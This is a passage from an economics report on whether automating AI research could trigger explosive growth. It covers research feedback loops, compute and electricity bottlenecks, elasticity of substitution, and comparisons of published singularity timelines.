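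These figures assume that experiments make up half of research costs. If they make up two-thirds, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.83, the bottom of Forethought's range, drops from 32 to 7.6. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant research labour could do. So if the higher cost share is right, either the elasticity is somewhat above 0.83 or computing power limits research sooner than Forethought expects.

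Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the limit, better software could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training within a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, still describes the evidence on this limit as mixed.

### Whether present feedback loops sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, a quantity that already reflects any shortage of people or chips. Progress would speed up without more people or training computing if

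return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Judging by past models, a tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They assume a return to research of 1, so each tripling of efficiency has to triple research effort. Each of the seven points must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

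No study has measured the increase in productivity per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clearly established benefit for engineers. Anthropic later surveyed its staff, who reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop does not yet sustain itself, because that would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

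The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies only to people's work, not to research effort as a whole. If experiments account for two-thirds of research costs and the elasticity is one, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The 9% is therefore a high estimate of the feedback loop's strength.

However, an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

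The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. If research effort still triples each year, a 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency would raise the threshold to 18% per point, and a 10-fold gain would lower it to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The calculation gives no firm answer for 2026, but it does identify the measurements needed for one.

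A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI could speed up work on one part of a training system while progress on the rest remained slow. If two parts each use half the computing, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short accelerations "growth spurts."

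### What the laboratories report about their own research

Most of the figures on how much AI contributes come from companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues gather the main ones, along with a METR survey of technical workers more generally.

| Who reported it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Staff's own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | about 4 times |
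| Anthropic, 2026 | Lines of code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times |
| Anthropic, 2026 | How often AI made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Share of research computing that runs AI for internal coding | 100 times its level six months earlier |
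| METR, May 2026 | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gains | 1.4 to 2 times |

None of these measures shows what share of software research AI performs, and more lines of code do not mean proportionally more discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows that the company now uses AI much more for coding, but a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less and could still be small. Chips that are running coding systems cannot run experiments, so the rise suggests that OpenAI considers AI's work worth having fewer chips for experiments.

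The six-year simulation starts with AI doing all software research, whereas the company figures mostly describe people who get more done with AI's help. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions comes closer to testing whether AI could replace researchers, but choosing well between possible next steps is only part of running a research programme. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but often fail at complex debugging.

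Jack Clark of Anthropic nevertheless estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That would bring the simulation's starting point much closer, but the AI researchers would still have to share chips with the experiments.

A METR test provides evidence that does not depend on company surveys. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. For human contributors, each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. That money covered both the chips for experiments and the cost of running the agents, so a larger computing budget would probably have helped little on this task. The result comes from one run on one small model,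 and more capable agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

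## Energy, chips and other physical inputs

An AI company can run more experiments and automated researchers by buying more chips, if enough chips and electricity are available. Growth models treat these physical inputs as capital that investment expands, as a fixed factor with a constant share of income, or as a complement that caps output. This choice can determine whether growth in the model explodes or stops.

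### Chips, land and energy in the production function

Davidson and colleagues treat chips as capital, so a richer economy buys more of them. GATE does much the same, although it makes fast expansion more expensive. In both models, spending more on chips is enough to end a shortage.

Investment cannot create more land, so a modeller may prefer to fix the supply of such an input and give it a constant share of income, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one. When Davidson and colleagues add a fixed factor that earns 10% of income to their model, the automation needed for an explosion rises only from 13% to 14%.

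The change is small because most of the feedback comes from better chips and software, and research on them uses no land or electricity in this model. If the fixed factor's 10% comes out of labour's 60%, a 1% rise in labour input in goods and services eventually raises output by 0.83% instead of 1%. The other terms in the explosion condition stay the same, so the sum falls from 7.53·f to 7.37·f, and the threshold rises from 13.3% to 13.6%. Even if the fixed factor took all of labour's share, the threshold would be only about 15%.

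The fixed factor matters more when machines take over the production of goods and services but not research. Full automation then gives a sum of 0.83 instead of exactly one, so adding machines can no longer sustain growth on its own.

In this variant, land is scarce but not a bottleneck. It would be a bottleneck if its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs were below one. The table starts with a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, then multiplies all the other inputs.

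| Other inputs multiplied by | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Fixed factor's share of income at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 100 | 63 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 99% |
| without limit | no ceiling | 10 | 2.7 | 100% |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output cannot rise more than tenfold, however much AI labour the economy has. The move from 13% to 14% therefore shows only that a fixed factor does little harm if the economy can substitute other inputs for it, which the variant assumes.

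### When computing power sets the pace

In most of the models so far, people are the input that eventually holds growth back. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy in which computing power takes over that role. People or computers can do each task:

amount of a task done = people + (computing power used / c)

Here c is the computing power needed to match one person at that task. Restrepo assumes c eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes the supply of computing power grows without limit.

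Restrepo then divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. It may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size while the economy grows. Restrepo uses "bottleneck" more broadly than usual, because he includes tasks with an elasticity of one.

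In the long run, computers do some of every essential task. If all work is essential, output becomes

Y = a · (computing power + people's work)

where a is a constant and people's work counts as the computing power it would take to replace them. Supplementary work that stays with people adds a limited amount to this. As computing power grows, people's contribution becomes a negligible part of the total, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

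The elasticity between tasks does not affect this result, because doubling computing power doubles the amount of every essential task that gets done, so none falls behind. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if people always keep 3% of tasks, because the economy cannot do without those tasks. Restrepo instead expects the last human tasks to be ones that growth does not need.

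If computers also do the research, output grows faster than computing power:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 3, Charles Jones's value for the whole economy, output grows by 40% a year when computing power grows by 30% a year. Jones's own formula for long-run growth uses population growth instead of growth in computing power.

Restrepo's model has no singularity because he takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy bought proportionally more chips, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of production and research would make growth explode. So Restrepo's model shows what follows from a particular supply of computing power, but doesn't explain how fast that supply can grow.

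In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) concentrate on this gap. They point out that his result requires computers to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, and that work cannot create rare earth minerals. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, but their makers are approaching the same limit, the size of an atom. Without better chips or algorithms, more computing power would cost proportionally more.

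Cost also affects how soon firms automate. Restrepo describes a transition in which AI can do a task, but firms wait until they have enough computing power to make automating it worthwhile. They start with the tasks that need the least computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people for these tasks would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

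### The supply of chips and electricity in 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes some of the most detailed figures on AI's electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and is projected to triple between 2025 and 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency's newer *World Energy Outlook* raises the 2030 figure slightly, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI.

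These are projections of what companies will manage to build, and they already allow for shortages. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can currently supply. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks on a timeline of up to six years:

- gas turbines
- transformers
- grid connections
- new transmission lines
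- memory chips
- advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit

The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

Transmission lines are especially slow to build. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that a renewable power project generally takes one to five years, while transmission can take three to five times as long. Some developers in the United States therefore plan to burn gas on site. To supply a data centre reliably, they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, and they face a shortage of turbines. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. The world's data centres now have a capacity of about 120 gigawatts, and TechRadar reports that another 120 should start operating before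 2030.

Construction can still be very fast in some places. The IEA has used satellite images to track 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. They should reach about 50 gigawatts once complete.

### A ceiling on the growth of computing power

The electricity supplied for computing and the amount of computing done per unit of electricity limit how fast computing power can grow. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple, which works out at 25% a year.

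For efficiency, a rough figure comes from Thompson and colleagues, who report that better hardware contributed a 45-fold gain to language models between 2014 and 2023. That is about 53% a year. They do not separate energy efficiency from other improvements in hardware, so the calculation has to assume that computing per watt improved at the same pace:

1.25 × 1.53 = 1.9

On these numbers, AI computing power can grow at most 1.9-fold a year, or about 25-fold between 2025 and 2030. The table compares this with the six-year simulation, in which the number of chips rises in step with output and hardware quality initially improves by 37% a year, continuously compounded. The later rows assume that hardware keeps improving at that pace, but in the simulation the improvement speeds up, so the true requirement is higher than those rows show.

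| | Growth of computing power per year |
|---|---|
| Ceiling from projected electricity supply | 1.9-fold |
| Needed at the start of the simulation | about 1.5-fold |
| Needed when output grows by 30% a year | 1.9-fold |
| Needed when output grows by 200% a year | at least 4.3-fold |

Projected electricity supply would therefore cover the early part of the simulation but not the end. The shortage would begin roughly when growth passes Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30% a year.

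The efficiency figure is the weakest part of this calculation. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If it kept to that pace in 2025 while electricity use rose by 50%, computing per watt must have more than doubled. At that rate, the ceiling would be about 2.7-fold, and the simulation would not reach it until output was growing by nearly 90% a year. If efficiency gains in AI chips slowed to 4% a year, as they did in ordinary processors, the ceiling would be 1.3-fold, too low even for the simulation's first year.

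The ceiling would also move dates in Restrepo's model. He cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for the world's present computing capacity and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, so matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times today's capacity. Reaching that would take 9 to 13 years if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and 18 to 25 years if it grows 1.9-fold. Better algorithms would shorten both waits, as would a lower estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's upper figure is 100 million simulated workers on 2023 hardware, at least a thousand times the number implied by the estimates Restrepo cites.

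A limit on electricity would not necessarily prevent the explosion in the model by Davidson and colleagues. If extra output could no longer go toward more chips, the sum in the explosion condition for the six-year scenario would fall only from 1.33 to 1.25. If hardware quality also stopped improving, it would fall to 1, the threshold. The explosion could happen without more electricity because better software gets more work out of the same chips. According to Thompson and colleagues, better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in computing power between 2014 and 2023, or about threefold a year. Whether software could keep improving at that pace on limited hardware depends partly on how much computing power experiments need.

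The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen even faster, by at least tenfold a year, because of improvements in both software and hardware. Total electricity use still rises because people use AI more and give it harder work. Generating video or working through a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

### Limits that delay growth and limits that cap it

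Nearly all the shortages the IEA describes are temporary. A company waiting for a grid connection will eventually get one, and a memory manufacturer can build another factory. Land, the supply of some materials and the heat that machines give off may instead cap output, because waiting does not ease these limits.

A delay matters more when the economy in the model grows faster. In the earlier example, where growth starts at 3% a year and explodes after about 33 years, a three-year wait for a power station makes little difference for almost three decades, because output takes more than three years to double during that period. In the six-year simulation, three years is half the time from the automation shock to the singularity, and building a transmission line may take longer than the full six years.

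A fixed delay in adding capacity also prevents output from becoming infinite on a particular date, though growth can still speed up without limit. Suppose everything the economy adds to its capacity depends on what it produced three years earlier. Output over the next three years then depends only on amounts that are already finite, so it must be finite too, and the same is true of each later three-year period. This holds only if every kind of growth involves the delay, and software that runs on existing chips can avoid most of it.

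Fast growth can reach even very distant physical limits within decades. Trammell and Korinek expect an explosive path to last only until something like land or energy becomes scarce. Sunlight allows energy use to grow 5,000-fold, which would take about 32 years at 30% a year. If energy use tripled every year, as output does at the end of the six-year simulation, it would take less than eight. Restrepo cites a possible long-run limit on computing of 10^54 operations a second, which is 10^33 times today's capacity. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that limit in 64 years.

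AI has more room to expand its electricity use than the economy as a whole. If AI's use triples by 2030 and accounts for three-quarters of the growth in data-centre demand, it will still be under 2% of the world's total. AI companies could also outbid other users for more. An economy that also needed vastly more steel, robots and transport would have to expand the entire energy supply, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% this year. If every unit of output needed a fixed amount of electricity and supply grew by at most 3.6% a year, output could grow no faster than 3.6% a year.

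Output can grow faster than energy use. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to GDP would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because much of the extra growth would come from services that use little energy. But the estimate assumes a modest boost, so it is a poor guide to an economy that triples in a year and has to build machines at the same rate.

### Whether investment would remove the shortages

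The usual reply to worries about physical inputs is that scarce inputs are profitable to supply. If another gigawatt of power let a company run millions more automated workers, the company could pay far more than today's price for a turbine or a grid connection, and suppliers would expand. Restrepo adds that advanced AI would help increase the supply of land and energy.

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75% increase in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA thinks investment in energy equipment and chip manufacturing could push data centres' electricity use above the agency's central projection after 2030.

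The same evidence shows why the reply is weaker over a few years. Turbine orders can rise by 70% much faster than manufacturers can add the factories to fill them, so at first the extra money mainly lengthens the queue and raises prices. Companies also can't fund all their data-centre investment themselves any more. They depend on lenders and shareholders, who could stop providing money if AI's profits disappoint, and a turbine manufacturer has to consider that risk before building a factory that will take years to pay for itself.

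Investment cannot remove a true cap on a physical input, but it can fund ways to work within the cap, such as recycling a scarce metal or designing a machine that needs less of it. In the models, these advances either reduce the amount of the input needed or raise the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs. Without them, the price of the scarce input rises while its quantity stays fixed.

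Share prices offer some evidence of which inputs investors consider scarce. The IEA found that the AI boom has not raised the value of the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand is too small relative to the sector's size. But shares in companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely linked to AI. Investors seem to expect a shortage of equipment rather than energy. That points to delays in the next few years, but it does not settle whether energy would limit a much larger economy.

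## When a bottleneck-free estimate is an upper bound on speed

Missing power lines, scarce experiments and tasks that only people can do all slow an economy down. A model without these bottlenecks therefore gives an upper bound on speed when it is compared with a version of itself that differs only in its elasticity of substitution. The bound often fails when the models also differ in other ways, or when someone compares a model with the real economy. The six years that Davidson and colleagues calculate between the automation shock and a singularity may therefore not be the shortest possible wait.

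### Why a lower elasticity never gives more output

Take an economy with two inputs, machines and everything else. At the start, machines earn a share s of income. Later the economy has m times as many machines and n times as much of everything else. With ρ calculated from the elasticity as before, the CES function gives

output compared with the start = [s · m^ρ + (1 − s) · n^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At an elasticity of one, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, m^s · n^(1−s). Both m and n start at 1, so output starts at 1 at every elasticity. The first 1% increase in machines also adds about s% to output at every elasticity. The elasticity therefore doesn't change the formula's description of the present economy, and affects output only as one input outgrows the other.

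Mathematicians call this expression a power mean. The power-mean inequality states that it never falls as ρ rises. For an elasticity below one, the comparison with Cobb-Douglas takes three steps:

1. The weighted average of two positive numbers is never smaller than their weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, and their geometric mean is 3.
2. Apply this to m^ρ and n^ρ, with weights s and 1 − s. The sum s · m^ρ + (1 − s) · n^ρ is then at least (m^s · n^(1−s))^ρ.
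3. Raise both sides to the power 1/ρ. This power is negative, so the larger side becomes the smaller one, just as 4 is more than 2 but 1/4 is less than 1/2. The left side is now output at the lower elasticity, the right side is Cobb-Douglas output, and the left side is never larger.

When both elasticities are below one, such as 0.5 and 0.3, the first step of the comparison is different. It uses the fact that if you raise positive numbers to a power above one and then average them, the result is never less than their average raised to the same power. For example, the average of the squares of 1 and 3 is 5, while the square of their average is 4. The rest of the argument is the same.

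The two sides are equal only when m equals n. If every input grows in proportion, none becomes scarce, so the elasticity doesn't matter. For this reason, the elasticity doesn't affect Restrepo's long-run result, in which computing power expands all essential work together.

The table shows output when machines initially earn a third of income and the other input stays constant.

| Machines multiplied by | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.3 |
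|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 1.032 | 1.031 | 1.030 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| without limit | no ceiling | 1.5 | 1.19 |

For a 10% increase, the three columns are almost identical, so the Cobb-Douglas upper bound is also a nearly exact estimate. For a tenfold increase, Cobb-Douglas gives a gain of 115%, about six times the gain at an elasticity of 0.3, so it is still a valid upper bound but a poor estimate. The first row shows that a shortage also does more harm when inputs are strong complements.

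A Cobb-Douglas estimate is an upper bound on speed only if the true elasticity of substitution is one or less. According to Tadepalli, calibrated models of AI-driven growth put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, and he varies it from 0 to 0.83 in his own simulations. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is lower than the calibrated values he lists. These values are all below one, but one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for computing and researchers was 2.58. At that elasticity, the tenfold increase would multiply output by 3.2, compared with 2.15 under Cobb-Douglas.

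Machines' initial share of income also has to be the same in both models. Suppose machines initially earn 10% of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy but a third in an economy with an elasticity of 0.3. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.07 in the first economy and 1.14 in the second, so the economy with the bottleneck gains more. With ten times as many machines as at the start, output is 1.26 times its initial level in the Cobb-Douglas economy and 1.19 times in the economy with the bottleneck.

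The same proof works for tasks if the weights are the fractions of tasks that AI and people do, and m and n are the amounts of labour going into each task. The inequality therefore holds whatever share of tasks is automated, provided that share is the same in both economies.

### From output to dates

In a growth model, this year's output pays for next year's chips, factories and research, so an advantage in output accumulates. A higher elasticity guarantees that the economy reaches a given output no later if three conditions hold:

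- Both versions start with the same technology and the same stocks of capital, and share every parameter except the elasticity.
- AI takes over the same tasks at the same time in both.
- An increase in one variable never slows the growth of another. More output pays for more chips, for example, and better software speeds up hardware research.

To see why, run both versions from the same day and suppose that the bottlenecked one is about to overtake in something, say the number of chips. At the first such moment, both have equally many chips, and the bottlenecked version has no more of anything else. By the power-mean inequality it produces no more output, so it cannot add chips any faster, and it does not overtake. The same argument applies to software, hardware quality and everything else that accumulates. (Exact ties need some extra care, which mathematicians handle with a comparison theorem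 for systems of this kind.)

The bottleneck-free version therefore reaches any given level of output no later than the bottlenecked version does. The same holds for infinite output, if the bottlenecked version ever reaches it.

Diminishing returns to research do not violate the third condition. Better software makes further improvements harder to find, but this effect depends on the level of software, which is the same in both versions at the moment one overtakes the other. The condition would fail if richer families had fewer children, because higher output would then slow population growth, and the bottleneck-free economy could eventually have fewer workers and researchers than the other.

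GATE may violate it too, because its planner knows the future. Without bottlenecks, the planner would foresee much greater wealth and might consume more now and invest less, so the bottleneck-free version could fall behind for the first few years. This problem doesn't arise in Davidson and colleagues' model or Jones and Tonetti's, because their economies always invest fixed shares of output.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the bound holds as long as machines are equally good at each task in both versions, even though the second condition looks doubtful. Firms choose when to automate, and strong complements keep human labour scarce and wages high, which gives firms more reason to replace people. The bottlenecked version could therefore automate sooner. But competing firms divide tasks between people and machines in the way that produces the most. The division used in the bottlenecked version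 would produce at least as much without bottlenecks, so the division firms choose without bottlenecks must also produce at least that much.

Growth rates need separate treatment because one economy can have higher output than another while growing more slowly, and many published dates mark the year when growth passes 30% or 200%. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all tasks each year for ten years and does a thousand times as much of each task as people did, while the people it replaces stop working. If the elasticity is one, output doubles every year. If it is 0.5, output grows by 11% in the first year, doubles in the ninth and rises a hundredfold in the tenth.

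Both economies end with a thousand times their original output, and the one without bottlenecks is ahead until the last day. But only the economy with bottlenecks ever triples its output in a year, so anyone who dates explosive growth from when the growth rate reaches 200% a year would find it only there. Jones and Tonetti describe a similar pattern, in which growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links.

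This matters less for the six-year figure, because in that simulation output becomes infinite soon after growth passes 200%, and the bound applies directly to infinite output.

### When automation continues in only one of the models

The six-year simulation holds the automation shares fixed after the shock, while GATE and the weak-links model let them rise. Comparing the simulation with either model therefore violates the second condition.

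An example shows how much this can matter. AI starts with 5% of tasks and puts as much labour into each as people put into each of theirs. Total AI labour then grows a thousandfold while the number of people stays the same, and anyone AI replaces moves to the remaining tasks. The table gives the resulting labour input as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity between tasks | AI still does 5% of tasks | AI now does 50% of tasks |
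|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 2.6 |

In each column, the economy without bottlenecks necessarily produces more. But a bottlenecked economy where AI does half the tasks produces more than a bottleneck-free economy where AI still does only 5% (2.6 compared with 1.4). It would produce more even if AI did only about a quarter of the tasks. At the six-year simulation's initial pace, AI labour grows a thousandfold in less than five years, so automation would have to rise from 5% to about 25% in that time for the bottlenecked economy to be ahead.

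A low elasticity between tasks doesn't guarantee that a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed shares gives an upper bound on speed, because firms can still replace people by automating more tasks.

The scenarios simulated by Davidson and colleagues imply a similar reversal in dates. The singularity comes 16 years after the shock if AI permanently does 15% of the tasks in every sector, and about one year after if it does all of them. With full automation, the elasticity between people's tasks and AI's no longer matters because people have no tasks left. A bottlenecked economy that automated everything within eight years would therefore reach the singularity after about nine years, seven years before a bottleneck-free economy that stayed at 15%.

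Automation could even be fast enough to raise AI's weight in labour input while AI labour multiplies. The Cobb-Douglas model with a fixed share would then give a lower bound on growth.

### Parameters fitted to a bottlenecked past

Even a model without bottlenecks is calibrated with data from an economy that has them. If a shortage slowed research in the past, the measured return to research may be too low, and a model that uses that estimate will include the effect of the shortage in its forecasts.

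Suppose the cumulative work of AI researchers rises tenfold, but the computing available for experiments only doubles. With equal cost shares and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, research effort rises 3.3-fold. If software also improves 3.3-fold, the true return to research is 1. An economist who counts only researchers would measure a tenfold rise in effort and calculate a return of 0.52.

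Suppose companies then build enough chips for researchers and experiments both to increase tenfold. Research effort and software quality also rise tenfold. A bottleneck-free model with a return of 0.52 would predict only a 3.3-fold improvement in software quality. Its forecast would be too slow, even though it includes no bottleneck, because the return was estimated from data from a period of shortage that has since ended.

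If experiments grew faster than staff, counting only staff instead overestimates the return, and the model predicts progress that is too fast. Its estimate is still an upper bound on speed, but a looser one. Which case applies to AI depends on whether experiments of any size count or only those close in size to the largest training runs.

Jones and Tonetti's robustness tests show how refitting changes a whole model. Their estimate of how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than people have depends on the elasticity they assume. For US private business since 1950, the minimum gap is 2.2 percentage points a year at an elasticity of 0.1, 3.6 points at 0.3 and 6.2 points at 0.5. The rough formula in their March draft then gives a feedback strength Φ of about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 respectively, and growth explodes when Φ is above one.

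Raising the elasticity in this model therefore speeds up growth in two ways. Each new machine adds more to output, and machines must also have improved faster to explain the same history. Refitting here makes the gap between the versions wider than the power-mean inequality alone would. To isolate the effect of weak links, we would have to hold the machines' rate of improvement constant, which meets the conditions for the bound. Letting that rate change so that both versions fit the past does not meet them.

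Other changes in calibration can outweigh the effect of the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% to 13% after the March draft, even though the elasticity apparently fell. The simulation in Charles Jones's May slides also starts faster, at 4.7% a year instead of 4.2%.

The gap between the six-year date and the roughly forty years to infinite income in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario doesn't measure the delay from bottlenecks either, because the two models also differ in their starting growth rates, returns to research and pace of automation. These differences would remain even if both models used the same elasticity.

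Jones and Tonetti's shortcut formula comes closer to such a measure, giving 23 years instead of about forty. But this estimate isn't fully bottleneck-free, because the formula's feedback strength already depends on the elasticity of 0.3.

### What the six-year figure bounds

The six-year simulation meets the conditions for one comparison, with a copy of itself that has the same shock and frozen automation shares but a lower elasticity. Six years is a valid lower bound on the wait in that copy, but it is almost useless as an estimate.

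With 5% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI labour could raise the labour input in goods production by about 8% at most, assuming displaced workers move to other tasks. Even with an elasticity of 0.9, the limit is 67%. The same limits apply to hardware and general research. Output in the copy therefore never reaches a singularity, although its software could keep improving faster and faster. In their column, Davidson and colleagues call this weakening of AI's contribution "endogenous dampening".

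The real economy is not such a copy, and several assumptions make the simulated economy grow more slowly than a bottleneck-free economy could.

One is the return to software research. The simulation uses 1, which is cautious compared with Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.8. A shortcut shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose AI does all software research, extra researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), and hardware stays on its initial trend. Software quality S, which starts at 1, then follows

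growth rate of S = g · exp(h·t) · S^e

where g is the initial growth of software (110% a year), h is the growth of hardware (37% a year) and t is the number of years since the shock. With λ at 1, the strength of the feedback e is 1 − 1/r. If r is above 1, software becomes infinite after

ln(1 + h/(e·g)) / h years

When hardware barely improves, this reduces to the earlier formula, 1/(e·g). When r is 1, software never becomes infinite in the shortcut, but it speeds up enough for output growth to pass 200% after a little under seven years. This is close to the published figure of six years, so the shortcut captures most of the full simulation, in which AI also speeds up chip design and a richer economy buys more chips.

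In the simulation, software reaches infinity after 4.9 years if the return is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, after 3 years if it is 1.2, and after a year and a half if it is 1.8. These dates depend on all of the simulation's unrealistic assumptions, including unlimited parallel research and enough chips to replace every software researcher on the first day. But they show that bottleneck-free models with the same starting growth rates can produce timelines shorter than six years.

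Holding the shares of resources fixed also slows progress in the simulation. When AI takes over software research, the people who used to do it no longer do any research, though some could presumably help design chips. If they increased the number of people in hardware research by half, and λ is 1 there as well, hardware progress would rise from 37% a year to about 54%. But retraining would take time, and not every programmer can design chips.

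The simulation also leaves out any immediate gain from replacing human researchers with AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this initial speed-up, along with the returns to later research and how far efficient computing is from its physical limits. They give a 60% probability that, once AI research is fully automated, more than three years of AI progress at the current pace would happen in one year.

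In the shortcut with a return of 1, software makes only about 1.2 years' worth of progress during the first year after the shock. The first twelve-month period with three years' worth of progress begins almost two and a half years after the shock. Davidson and Houlden thus consider it more likely than not that AI progress will at some point be faster than software progress at the start of the six-year simulation. Their estimate doesn't include a date for GDP, however, and AI could make several years' worth of progress in one year without much effect on an economy that still needs people for most tasks.

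Freezing AI's share of other tasks at 5% also slows the simulation. But the simulation leaves out factors that would slow growth as well as factors that would speed it up. It has no training delays, no separate need for experiments and no limit on electricity. It also leaves out a rise in chip prices as demand grows, which Epoch AI considers possible, though better technology would tend to lower prices again. Leaving out these constraints makes a bottleneck-free estimate too fast, but it may still not be an upper bound if it also leaves out factors that would speed growth up. GATE's default run is not an upper bound for the same reason, because general technology stands still in it and AI systems never do research.

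To get a real upper bound, a modeller would have to choose the plausible value that gives the fastest growth for every uncertain number and assume that AI takes over tasks as early as possible. Davidson and colleagues come closest with the scenario in which AI does everything from the first day and the singularity arrives after about a year. But that scenario still uses the cautious value for the return to software research and keeps shares of resources fixed. Removing those assumptions would shorten the estimate further, but the result would be of little use for forecasting the coming decades, because people disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do every task.

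### The published dates compared

The dates below measure different things from different starting points. A date marked "conditional" follows from assumptions that its authors do not claim will come true. None of the figures is an upper bound on how fast the real economy can grow.

| Estimate | What starts the clock | Event and date | Limits included | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, main scenario | AI takes over all software research and 5% of other tasks | Growth above 200% a year after about 6 years | Diminishing returns to research, but no bottlenecks | Conditional; also a bound for the same model with a lower elasticity |
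| Davidson and colleagues, 15% in every sector | AI takes over 15% of all tasks | Growth above 200% a year after 16 years | Same as above | Same as above |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI research becomes fully automatic | Over three years of AI progress within one year, with 60% probability | Diminishing returns and limits on efficient computing | Forecast, conditional on automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, March draft, past continues | Simulation begins in 2020 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Complementary tasks, elasticity 0.3 | Conditional |
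| Jones and Tonetti, March draft, computer industry's pace | Simulation begins in 2020 | Infinite income around 2060, or never if some tasks always need people | Complementary tasks, elasticity 0.3 | Conditional |
| Jones, May slides, faster scenario | Simulation begins in 2020 | Growth of 13% a year in 2040 | Complementary tasks, elasticity not given | Conditional |
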